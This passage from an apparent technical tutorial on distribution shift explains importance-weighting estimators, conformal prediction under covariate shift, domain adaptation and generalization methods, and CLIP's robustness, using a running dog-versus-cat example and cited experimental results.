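A classifier that separates training inputs from deployment inputs, as in the shift tests of the previous section, avoids estimating either density. The developer pools equal numbers of each and trains the classifier to give r(x), the probability that input x came from deployment. By Bayes' rule,

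r(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), so r(x) / (1 − r(x)) = q(x) / p(x) = w(x)

The weight is therefore the odds that the input came from deployment. In an equal pool, 450 of every 475 short-haired dogs come from deployment, so r is 0.947 and the odds are 18. If the pool is unequal, the developer multiplies the odds by the number of training inputs and divides by the number of deployment inputs. The method needs accurate probabilities, especially near 1. If the classifier gave short-haired dogs a probability of 0.97, their weight would be 32, and at 0.92 it would be 11.5.

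Kernel mean matching chooses weights without a classifier, by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the weighted training inputs and the deployment inputs. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) requires each weight to lie between 0 and a cap B, and the average weight to be close to 1. With the crude kernel from the previous section, which scores two animals as 1 if they are of the same kind, the weights 0.105, 18, 1 and 1 bring the discrepancy to zero. With a cap of 10, short-haired dogs could make up at most 25% of the weighted sample, and some discrepancy would remain.

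Direct density-ratio fitting gives a formula for the weight of any input. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, model w(x) as a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on deployment inputs, each with a height of zero or more. If the weights are right, w(x)p(x) equals q(x). The method therefore picks the heights that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q(x) to w(x)p(x), which amounts to

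maximise the average of log w(x) over deployment inputs, with the average of w(x) over training inputs equal to 1

This problem has a single best value, so a computer can solve it reliably. The developer chooses the width of the bumps by cross-validation on the deployment inputs, which are usually plentiful. Kernel mean matching doesn't allow this kind of cross-validation, because it gives weights only for the training inputs.

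Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues compared the methods on nine benchmark datasets with 100 labelled training examples each. The table gives the error after weighting as a multiple of the error without it:

| How the weights were estimated | Average over nine datasets | Best and worst dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Direct density-ratio fitting | 0.94 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Kernel mean matching, medium kernel width | 0.98 | 0.86 to 1.12 |
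| Kernel mean matching, large kernel width | 1.20 | 0.87 to 1.95 |
| Classifier (logistic regression) | 1.06 | 0.92 to 1.30 |
| Two separate density estimates | 1.07 | 0.87 to 1.22 |

The researchers' own method had an average gain of 6% and never increased the error, whereas the other methods often did. With only 100 labelled examples, the noise that weighting adds can easily outweigh the benefit of the correction.

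### Choosing a model with weighted validation

Ordinary cross-validation can choose the wrong model under feature shift. In the braking example it would choose the line 1.62x − 0.44 over the line 2.38x − 1.21, which does better in deployment. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out loss by its weight, which reverses the ranking of the two lines. They proved that when the method holds out one example at a time and the weights are known, the score equals, on average, the deployment loss of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof applies the weighting identity to each held-out example, so it holds for any loss and any kind of model.

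The developer can use this method to choose how strongly to weight. The same paper raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting and 1 means full weighting. At λ = 0.5, the weights in the braking example become 1/3 and 3, which give the two ranges equal influence. The fitted line becomes 2x − 0.67. Compared with full weighting, the error rises from 0.063 to 0.089, but the effective sample size also rises, from 123 to 360. That could be a good trade-off when examples are few or noisy.

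The researchers tested the choice of λ by fitting straight lines to 150 noisy points from a curve, with the deployment inputs mostly to the right of the training inputs. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average deployment error was 0.356 when ordinary cross-validation chose λ and 0.077 when weighted cross-validation did. Choosing the best λ with hindsight gave 0.069. These tests used the true weights. Estimated weights gave similar results, but the problem had only one input feature, which makes the weights easy to estimate.

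### Huge weights and clipping

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen cap with the cap. It reduces noise but introduces bias, because the weighted sample no longer matches deployment.

Suppose the developer clips the dog weights at 5. The 25 short-haired dogs then have 125 units of weight out of 675, or 19%, instead of the correct 45%. The effective sample size rises from 116 to about 403, but the estimated error rate becomes 12.7%, when the true rate in deployment is 28.1%. The random error in the estimate, which comes mostly from having only 25 short-haired dogs, falls from about 4 percentage points to about 2. Clipping makes this estimate worse because it adds 15 points of bias and removes only about 2 points of random error. It makes more sense when a single example has a large share of the total weight. If one photograph had a weight of 200 in a total of 1,000, the estimated error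 rate would change by 20 points depending on whether the program got that photograph right.

Weights can also have no upper limit, although most theory assumes either that they have one or that the developer knows them exactly. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and deployment inputs have density −log x. The weight grows without limit as x approaches 0, but inputs that close to 0 are rare, so the average squared weight is only 2 and the effective sample size is half the real one. Weights are also unbounded when training and deployment inputs follow bell curves of equal width with different centres. A thousand training examples then count as about 370 if the centres are one standard deviation apart, and as less than one if they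 are three apart.

Liu, Fan and colleagues estimate such weights indirectly. They first compare deployment with a mixture of training and deployment:

φ(x) = q(x) / ((1 − α) · p(x) + α · q(x))

This ratio cannot exceed 1/α, which makes it easier to estimate. The researchers cap the estimate slightly below that limit and convert it back to a weight with w = (1 − α)φ / (1 − αφ). For α = 1/2, the short-haired dogs have φ = 1.89, which converts back to 18. The cap matters because the conversion magnifies errors near the limit. For example, an estimate of 1.95 would give a weight of 39. The researchers proved that regression with these weights learns at close to the best possible rate for a certain range of problems. The proof requires the weights to have a finite average when raised to some power above 2, and the supply of unlabelled inputs to grow fast enough as the labelled set grows.

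### No short-haired dogs to weight up

Reweighting can't help the collie club, because its training data contain no photographs of short-haired dogs. The weighted error rate is also misleadingly low. Suppose the club's thousand training photographs show 500 long-haired dogs and 500 cats, and its program calls every short-haired dog a cat but is wrong about only 2% of the other animals. The weighted training data give an error rate of 11 in a thousand, but the program makes 461 mistakes in a thousand in deployment.

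Fang, Lu and colleagues proved in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that if some deployment inputs lie outside the training support, the weighted risk underestimates the deployment risk of every model, provided the loss is always positive, as cross-entropy is. One warning sign is an average weight below 1 over the training data, and at the collie club the average is 0.55. Kernel mean matching and direct density-ratio fitting both force the average to about 1, so they hide this sign.

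Whether the resulting model fails depends on luck. Fang, Lu and colleagues placed two classes in a grid of four squares, with training data only in the two left-hand squares. When each right-hand square had the same label as its left-hand neighbour, a network trained on the weighted data did well. When the right-hand labels were swapped, it did badly, and in theory its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Their fix uses a small labelled sample from deployment. They weight the training data to match the deployment examples that resemble it, and add the other examples to the training set. This worked on both versions of the grid with only four labelled deployment examples, one per square. In the dog example, it would mean labelling some short-haired dogs.

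### Many features, most of them irrelevant

The weights have to account for every difference in the inputs, including differences that have nothing to do with the label. Suppose the braking data also record each car's colour, which is unrelated to speed and has no effect on braking. In training 90% of the cars are white and 10% are red, and in deployment the shares are reversed. The weights are now 1/81, 1 or 81, and the average squared weight is 8.1 × 8.1, or about 66. A thousand examples therefore count as 15 instead of 123. Photographs have thousands of such features. If the new camera leaves a recognisable trace in every picture, a good classifier will separate old photographs from new ones perfectly and give every training photograph a weight near zero.

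*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the weights in a smaller space. The method trains a network on the labelled training data to reduce each input to a few features that predict the label, estimates weights from those features alone, and then fits a weighted classifier to the features. If the features keep everything relevant to the label, irrelevant differences such as car colour average out.

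In their theory, using d learned features instead of p original ones improves the bound on the excess risk from about n^(−β/(2β+p)) to about n^(−β/(2β+d)), where β is the smoothness of the functions involved. For β = 2, p = 20 and d = 2, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as much data with the original features and 8 times as much with the learned ones. The researchers also compared four versions of the method on six synthetic and real datasets, and the full version had the highest average accuracy.

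The network may discard something relevant. If it kept only coat length, the weights would be 0.19 for long-haired animals and 1.89 for short-haired ones. Short-haired dogs would then make up 47 in a thousand of the weighted photographs, compared with 450 in deployment, because they would get the same weight as short-haired cats. This is the concept shift inside a model described in an earlier section. It is more likely when the training data contains a strong shortcut.

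Reweighting is also circular for deep networks, because good weights require good features, and those features come from the network being trained with the weights. Fang, Lu and colleagues describe an earlier method of theirs, dynamic importance weighting, which estimates weights for each small batch of training data from the network's current features or losses and then updates the network.

### Weights that fade during training

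A more basic problem is that the weights can lose their effect as a deep network trains, as Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, using 5,000 training images of each and 17 different class weightings, from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images a network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relation between the two. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a test image, compared with 78% of models that had the same class weights but different random seeds, so changing the class weights affected the predictions no more than changing the seed did.

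These were class weights, which correct label shift, but the explanation applies to any weights. A large network can classify every training example correctly, and it can then reduce its loss further just by making its scores larger. When an example's score z in favour of the right answer is large, its cross-entropy loss is about e^(−z). Multiplying that loss by 18 gives

18 · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − 2.9))

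so the weight has the same effect as lowering the score by 2.9. That matters when scores are around 2 but not when they are in the hundreds. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave the first formal account. For linear classifiers and separable data, training converges to the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class, whatever the weights. A weight of 3 is like including three copies of a photograph, and copies do not change where the nearest examples are.

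Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. They cautioned that the strength of the penalty then determines how much the weights count, and that there is no principled way to set it. Discarding some of the training images of one class, instead of giving them less weight, did change the predictions. For the dog program, though, matching the deployment mix this way would leave only about 56 of every thousand photographs.

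Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blamed the loss rather than the size of the network. They replaced cross-entropy with a loss that falls like 1/z for large scores. With this loss, a weight of 18 has the same effect as dividing the score by 18, which matters however large the scores become. One test used photographs of faces, divided by hair colour and sex into four groups, with only 33 training images in the smallest. The weights had little effect with cross-entropy but improved accuracy with the new loss. Across their experiments, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 points. Stopping training early helped both losses. The new loss often worked best with weights more extreme than the true ratios, so the weighting identity no longer gives the right weights.

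Later work has mostly confirmed the original finding. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced it on CIFAR-10. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022), Zhai, Dan and colleagues extended the theory to methods that keep changing the weights during training. They also showed that a penalty does not help if it is too weak to lower training accuracy much.

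In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the early stage of training, when weights do help. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it was learning all four at a similar pace by step 70. In their simplified model, training eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights.

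Weighting also works when the developer retrains only a network's last layer, which usually has too few parameters to fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, showed that the rare class then needs a larger weight than the usual one, which is the ratio of the class sizes. If one class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per parameter, their formula for a simple case gives the rare class a weight of 7 instead of 4. If there are too few examples per parameter, no weight makes the two classes' error rates equal.

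Once the dog program's network has memorised all 25 short-haired dogs, its loss on them is almost zero, so multiplying that loss by 18 has little effect. If the network still misclassifies new pointers, the developer needs to stop training earlier, retrain only the last layer, or find more photographs.

### Prediction sets that remain valid

The same weights can correct a model's uncertainty estimates without changing the model. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In the simplest version, the developer holds back some labelled examples for calibration and records the size of the model's error on each. The set for a new input is every value within a certain distance of the prediction, chosen so that 90% of the calibration errors are smaller than it (strictly, slightly more than 90%, to allow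 for the new example). This method makes no assumptions about the model, but it requires the calibration data and the new input to come from the same distribution.

In the braking example, the line 1.62x − 0.44 is within 0.34 of the truth for 90% of training inputs but for only 59% of deployment inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues correct the intervals by weighting the calibration errors. With weights of 1/9 and 9, the threshold rises from 0.34 to 0.95, and the interval contains the truth for 90% of deployment inputs. The predictions are as poor as before, but the wider intervals now reflect the size of their errors.

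The exact method also allows for the new input's own weight. Calibration example i gets the share

w(x_i) / (sum of the calibration weights + w(x))

of the total, where x is the new input, and the remaining share goes to an infinitely large error. If that share exceeds 10%, a 90% interval has to include every possible answer. With 50 calibration examples in the braking problem, an input from the upper range has a share of about 9/59, or 15%, so its interval is infinite. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) notes that large weights can make sets infinite without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee is then true but useless.

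Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise that aircraft wing sections make. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% of the time after the researchers shifted the inputs. Weighted intervals contained it 90.8% of the time under the same shift, though this figure varied more between random splits of the data because the effective sample size was smaller. The researchers knew the true weights because they had created the shift.

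*Calibrated for Which Policy?* proves that using estimated weights lowers the guaranteed coverage by no more than the average error in the weights. If the estimates are off by 0.05 on average, a 90% prediction set still contains the truth at least 85% of the time. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage may be lower with the one set the developer has. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a guarantee for a single calibration set by aiming for higher coverage than the developer needs, and includes a way to choose a clipping level.

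Laghuvarapu and colleagues compute the weights with kernel mean matching, and bound the coverage error by one term that grows with the remaining discrepancy and another that shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size. The bound is loose, since the second term alone is 56 percentage points with an effective sample size of 123 and 95% confidence. In tests on predicting the properties of molecules, the method cut the gap between target and actual coverage by more than half compared with existing approaches. A selective version gives no prediction set for deployment inputs unlike anything in the calibration data. At the collie club, it might set aside the short-haired dogs for a person to check.

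All these methods need a sample of deployment inputs, or knowledge of their distribution, before they can set the weights. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, deal with deployment data that mix known subtypes in unknown proportions. They train a second classifier to estimate the probability λ_k that a new input belongs to subtype k. The threshold is the smallest number t for which

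sum over k of λ_k · (number of calibration errors of subtype k up to t) / (n_k + 1) ≥ 90%

where n_k is the number of calibration examples of that subtype. For a photograph that probably shows a short-haired dog, the threshold depends mostly on how the program did on other short-haired dogs, so the developer doesn't need to know how common they are in deployment.

The guarantee for single inputs requires the subtype classifier's probabilities to be accurate for every possible mix. A second version averages the probabilities over a batch of deployment inputs, and needs them to be right only on average for each mix. A third version, for data without recorded subtypes, weights the calibration examples by their similarity to the new input and ignores the least similar ones, but it has no proven guarantee. In tests on images, the methods kept coverage close to the target across different mixes,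 while ordinary conformal prediction gave too much or too little. The methods also improved the detection of false answers from language models. The guarantees cover new mixes of the subtypes found in the calibration data, but not a subtype missing from it, such as a new breed.

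## Broader training data, pretraining and adaptation

Reweighting the training photographs cannot add ones that are missing. If the dog-versus-cat program learned from too few short-haired dogs, or none, the developer has to change what it learns. Tamang and colleagues sort the methods for doing this by the deployment data they use: transfer learning uses labelled data, domain adaptation uses unlabelled data, and domain generalization uses none.

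### Labelled photographs from deployment

The most direct repair is to photograph short-haired dogs, label them and retrain the network on the old and new photographs together. Fine-tuning takes less computation. It continues training the existing network on the new labelled examples, usually in small steps so that the network stays accurate on the old ones. The developer can adjust every parameter or only the last layer. In the breed experiments, adjusting only the last layer was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy.

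A few labels per class can be enough if the starting model is good. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images. It turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, and its training brings each picture's list close to its caption's. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so it needs no labelled examples of the task. *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning* (Brahma, Roy and Biswas, 2025) compares CLIP used this way with a version tuned on a few labelled images using MaPLe, a method that adds some adjustable numbers to the text and image inputs and leaves the rest of CLIP fixed.

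| Images | CLIP without labels | CLIP with a few labels |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (mini-ImageNet) | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Aircraft | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Quick sketches | 61.5% | 72.5% |
| Satellite images | 47.7% | 75.5% |
| Handwritten characters | 28.1% | 77.8% |
| Skin lesions | 22.4% | 32.0% |

Labels added nothing on everyday photographs, which CLIP already classified almost perfectly. They added 50 points on handwritten characters but only 10 on skin lesions, where a developer would need many more. On three other datasets, the researchers gave CLIP placeholder names for the classes, and labels added 29 to 44 points. Part of that gain must come from connecting the placeholders to the right pictures, which has nothing to do with feature shift.

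Brahma and colleagues also tried to predict whether labels would help. They measured the average distance between classes in CLIP's embeddings, m_T for the class names and m_V for the images, and computed 1/m_T + 1/m_V − 2. The result is small when CLIP already separates the classes well, and it was 0.15 for the everyday photographs and 1.30 for the satellite images. But it doesn't predict the size of the gain from labels, since skin lesions had a higher value than satellite images and gained much less.

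When short-haired dogs are rare but not absent, a small labelled set can also be used to train a better last layer. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that freezes the features of an ordinarily trained network and replaces its last layer with several classifiers. Each classifier has one prototype per class, a point in feature space, and gives a class higher probability the closer the photograph's features are to that class's prototype. Training penalises similarity between prototypes of the same class, so one "dog" prototype could end up among collies and another among pointers. The method then averages the classifiers' probabilities. It needs class labels but no record of coat length, and on nine datasets it often beat earlier methods on the worst-scoring group.

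### Aligning unlabelled photographs

Suppose the developer has thousands of deployment photographs and no labels for them. Alignment methods train the network to produce features with the same distribution in training and deployment, in the hope that a last layer fitted to one will then work on the other. DANN, the method from the satellite-image example, does this with two classifiers that pull against each other:

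1. Take a batch of labelled training photographs and a batch of unlabelled deployment photographs.
2. Pass both through the network's early layers, which turn each photograph into a list of features.
3. Let the last layer label the training photographs "dog" or "cat", and compute the label loss.
4. Let a separate domain classifier guess from the features which batch each photograph came from, and compute its domain loss.
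5. Adjust the last layer to lower the label loss and the domain classifier to lower the domain loss. Adjust the early layers to lower (label loss − λ × domain loss), which keeps the features useful for labelling but makes the domain classifier's task harder.
6. Repeat with new batches until the domain classifier does little better than chance.

This could work at the collie club. Its program labels half of the training photographs "dog" but only about 6% of the deployment photographs, because it misclassifies the short-haired dogs as cats. The domain classifier can use that difference to tell the two sets apart. The cats look the same in both sets, so the network cannot move them to the dog side without misclassifying training cats. To even out the features, it has to move the 450 short-haired dogs to the dog side, which is correct.

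Now suppose that the cats are unfamiliar too. The training set has 500 collies and 500 Persian cats, and deployment has 500 pointers and 500 Siamese cats. The features match perfectly whether the network puts the pointers with the collies and the Siamese with the Persians, or the pointers with the Persians and the Siamese with the collies. Either way, training accuracy is 100% and the domain classifier does no better than chance, but deployment accuracy is 100% with the first match and zero with the second. Nothing in DANN's loss favours the right match, as expected from the impossibility results.

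When the classes are not as common in deployment as in training, perfectly aligned features make some errors unavoidable. If a program answers "dog" for half of the training photographs, it will also do so for half of the deployment photographs. If those are 300 pointers and 700 Siamese cats, it answers "dog" 500 times, but only 300 photographs show dogs, so at least 200 of the 1,000 answers are wrong.

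Looser alignment constrains the features less but can still match the wrong classes. CORAL, for example, matches only the features' means and covariances. C-DANN matches the features within each class, which would prevent the swap if the developer knew the classes. For unlabelled photographs, the developer would have to use the program's own predictions, which already classify the pointers as cats.

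### Adapting at test time

Test-time adaptation updates the model from the inputs that arrive during use, without going back to the training data. The simplest version, BN-Adapt, changes only the network's batch-normalization layers. These rescale each feature a inside the network:

rescaled feature = (a − mean) / standard deviation

An ordinary network keeps using the mean and standard deviation it stored for each feature during training. BN-Adapt replaces these with each feature's mean and standard deviation over a batch of new photographs, then classifies that batch with every other parameter unchanged.

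Suppose a feature that responds to muzzles has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training. A clear muzzle gives 14, which rescales to +1. A dim camera halves all the feature's values, so the same muzzle gives 7. With the training mean and standard deviation, 7 rescales to −0.75, which suggests a missing muzzle. With the new mean of 5 and standard deviation of 2, it rescales to +1 again.

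BN-Adapt fails if the mean has changed because the mix of animals has changed. If the feature averages 12 for dogs and 8 for cats, a batch of only dogs has a mean of 12. An average dog then rescales to zero, which in training meant an animal halfway between a dog and a cat. BN-Adapt therefore suits a new camera much better than a new mix of animals.

### Preparing without deployment data

Developers often have to train a model before they know where customers will use it. One way to prepare is data augmentation, which alters training photographs in ways that leave the label unchanged, such as cropping, flipping or changing the colours. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe it as removing features: the more a developer varies colour, the less the model can rely on it. The developer has to choose the right variation. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues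 (2022) found in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* that colour changes harmed accuracy on tissue slides but were essential on two sets of artificial images. For the dog program, colour changes would do little to reduce its reliance on coat length. An image generator that redraws collies with short coats would be more suitable, if it could draw them convincingly.

A sensitivity penalty works on the model instead of the photographs. Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, adds a term to the loss:

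total loss = label loss + λ × average of Tr(JᵀJ Σ′)

J is the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each internal feature changes when each part of the input changes slightly. Σ′ is a matrix that sets which directions of input change the penalty covers. It should cover every direction in Σ_task, the average of ΔΔᵀ, where Δ is a change that deployment makes to an input without affecting its label.

Rajput proved how the distribution of the penalty across inputs affects a simplified linear model. For example, a model might have two inputs, brightness and sharpness, of which only brightness varies in deployment. The drift is the average squared change this causes in the model's output. With λ = 1 and a total penalty of 2, an even spread divides the model's sensitivity to brightness by 3 and so cuts the drift to 1/9 of its original value. Putting the whole penalty on brightness cuts it to 1/25. Putting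 it all on sharpness leaves the drift unchanged, however large λ is. Rajput therefore recommends an even spread when nobody knows which inputs will change.

Low drift does not guarantee high accuracy. A model that ignores its input has no drift, and the even penalty also divides the sensitivity to useful inputs by 3. The theory assumes that the same small random changes apply to every input, which suits sensor noise better than the difference between a collie and a pointer. Rajput reports that in seven domains some version of the penalty beat training without a penalty, but the theorems do not extend to deep networks.

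In worst-case training, or distributionally robust optimisation, the developer specifies a range of possible shifts and then minimises the largest loss within it. Hanada, Akahane and colleagues (2026) describe this range with importance weights in *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift*. Each of the n training examples can have any weight between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, as long as the weights sum to n. They use this to choose sensors for a product whose buyers will later fit their own models. The method discards a sensor only if the best model provably leaves it out under every allowed set of weights.

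The guarantee covers only shifts within the stated range. The original dog program makes 35 mistakes per thousand training photographs. With δ = 0.5, the worst case gives each misclassified photograph a weight of 1.5, for an error rate of 5.25%. The actual rate in deployment is 28.1%. Since δ must be below 1, no weight in this scheme can reach 2, but the short-haired dogs need a weight of 18. A range wide enough to include the real shift would also include many that will never happen, and training for those too would make the model less accurate.

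Group DRO narrows the worst case to groups the developer has named. During training, it gives more weight to whichever group has the largest loss, which in the dog example would be the short-haired dogs. The developer needs to know the groups and have some examples of each.

### Whether the special methods beat ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalization, tested with different datasets, networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran eight of them and compared them with ordinary training under the same conditions, training 45,900 networks on seven image datasets. One dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Models were trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth.

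They also compared three ways of choosing each method's settings: by accuracy on familiar data, by accuracy on a training domain held out in turn, and by accuracy on labelled test-domain data, which a developer would not normally have. These are average accuracies on the unfamiliar domains:

| Method | Chosen on familiar data | Chosen on a held-out domain | Chosen with test-domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
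| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD matching | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a percentage point on average. How the settings are chosen appears to matter more than the method, but most of that effect comes from one dataset of coloured digits, in which the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain. Without that dataset, ordinary training scores about 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.6% under the three ways of choosing settings.

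This result provides little evidence about adaptation with deployment photographs, because DANN and CORAL could only align the training domains with one another. Ordinary training also benefited from fine-tuning a large pretrained network and using strong augmentation. That probably explains why Wiles and colleagues, who tested 19 methods and trained more than 85,000 models, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They counted pretraining and augmentation among the methods they tested, and those two often gave large gains over a plain network.

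Wiles and colleagues also separated three kinds of shift. When some values of a feature were rare in training, like the short-haired dogs, pretraining helped most consistently. When values were missing from training, pretraining and standard augmentation did best. When a feature matched the label in training but not in the test, a generator that redrew images with the feature changed worked best. No method was best in every case, and on tissue slides from a new hospital, augmentation or DANN beat pretraining. More complicated methods, including BN-Adapt, brought limited improvement or none, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had considered test-time adaptation promising. In most cases, Wiles and colleagues chose settings using data that resembled the test data, so a developer without such data can expect smaller gains.

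*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) hypothesizes that one reason added penalties disappoint is that they raise the error on the training domains, which can cancel any benefit elsewhere. Later tests have not overturned the 2020 result for training objectives. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), no alternative objective significantly beat ordinary training overall. The best one gained 0.8 points on average, and 2.0 and 2.3 points with two particular networks.

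The picture changed more when researchers began with CLIP. As *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes it, newer methods try to preserve the general features that a pretrained model already has, where older ones tried to learn such features from the training domains. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues measured how much these methods add. Before any fine-tuning, they scored how close CLIP placed each test image to the name of its correct class. They then fine-tuned the model on other domains and reported results separately for well-matched and poorly matched images:

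| Method | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on other domains | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO with parameter averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Training that includes labelled test-domain images | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on domains other than the test domain made CLIP worse. CLIPood and MIRO, which keep the model close to its pretrained state, beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 10 points on the poorly matched images, so some special methods now have a clear advantage. But training on labelled images from the test domain added another 19 points. On poorly matched pictures from wildlife cameras, the best method without labels from the new location scored 24.9%, compared with 83.2% for training with them. For a developer who can get labels, that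 gap is a strong reason to pay for them before working on a new algorithm.

### What CLIP learned from the web

CLIP performed far better under feature shift than earlier networks. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's categories. An ImageNet-trained network that gets 68% on photographs would be expected to get about 14% on the sketches, but CLIP-type models with similar scores on photographs get close to 50%. One explanation is that huge, varied training sets teach more general features. Another is that these models' training images come from the web and include many sketches, so the test is no longer a shift for them.

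*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, tested this by removing training images and retraining. The researchers began with 200 million captioned web images and added ImageNet. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet image and deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million images and left a training set no closer to the sketches than ImageNet is. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the 14% expected of an ImageNet model. The same procedure for a test set of paintings, toys and other depictions lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

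Close copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But the deletion left many other drawings in the training set. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats, chairs and trees.

Some of the same researchers returned to this gap a year later. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural photographs, renditions (drawings, paintings and the like) or unclear cases. They used most of these to train classifiers that sorted the whole collection, with thresholds strict enough to make 98% of the accepted images correct on a validation set. At least 11 million renditions turned out to have survived the deletions of 2023. The researchers then trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of 57 million images and tested it on cleaned test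 sets:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. The ratio between the first and third rows hardly changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. There is therefore no sign that more photographs alone would close the gap, although nobody has run the experiment on billions of images.

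Together, the two experiments show that CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog without training on sketches of dogs, but benefits greatly from training on sketches of other things. The more natural photographs a training set had, the fewer renditions the model needed to reach a given accuracy. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that models need varied training domains to succeed on new ones. It also finds that a model trained on a class and a style separately can still fail when the two appear together, and sometimes does worse than on a style missing from training altogether.

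Similarity to the training images is also a fairly weak guide to which images a fine-tuned model will classify correctly. Teterwak and colleagues found that the match between an image and its class name predicted accuracy much better. An image can closely resemble training images whose captions never mention the object, such as street scenes where the car is small and the caption describes the architecture.

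### Familiar cases disappear and rarer ones remain

For the dog program, pretraining on web images probably removes most of the original problem. Pointers, papillons and clipped poodles are common on the web, and a developer who started from CLIP would be unlikely to see a 60% error rate on short-haired dogs. More sophisticated methods therefore help less. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a method that uses information about each image's style improved most models on PACS, but the gain was marginal or absent for the largest ones. The smaller benefit of ImageNet pretraining on unseen subtypes is consistent with a large benefit from web pretraining, because ImageNet is thousands of times smaller than today's web collections.

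Models still do worse on rarer inputs. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, warns that models that do well on everyday photographs may degrade sharply on medical images, charts and screenshots, and that slightly rewording a question can change the answer. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reviews several recent benchmarks in which blurred or otherwise distorted images lowered accuracy. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), Chengyu, MaungMaung and colleagues tested CLIP, BLIP2 and SigLIP2 on deliberately difficult images. They found large drops in performance for CLIP, and that versions of CLIP hardened against one kind of attack could be more vulnerable to naturally difficult images. These models are much weaker than the best general-purpose systems of late 2026, so the size of the drops may be out of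 date.

For language models, the earlier experiments with invented biographies support both readings. Larger models could learn rarer material, but even they learned very little from material that appeared below a certain frequency.

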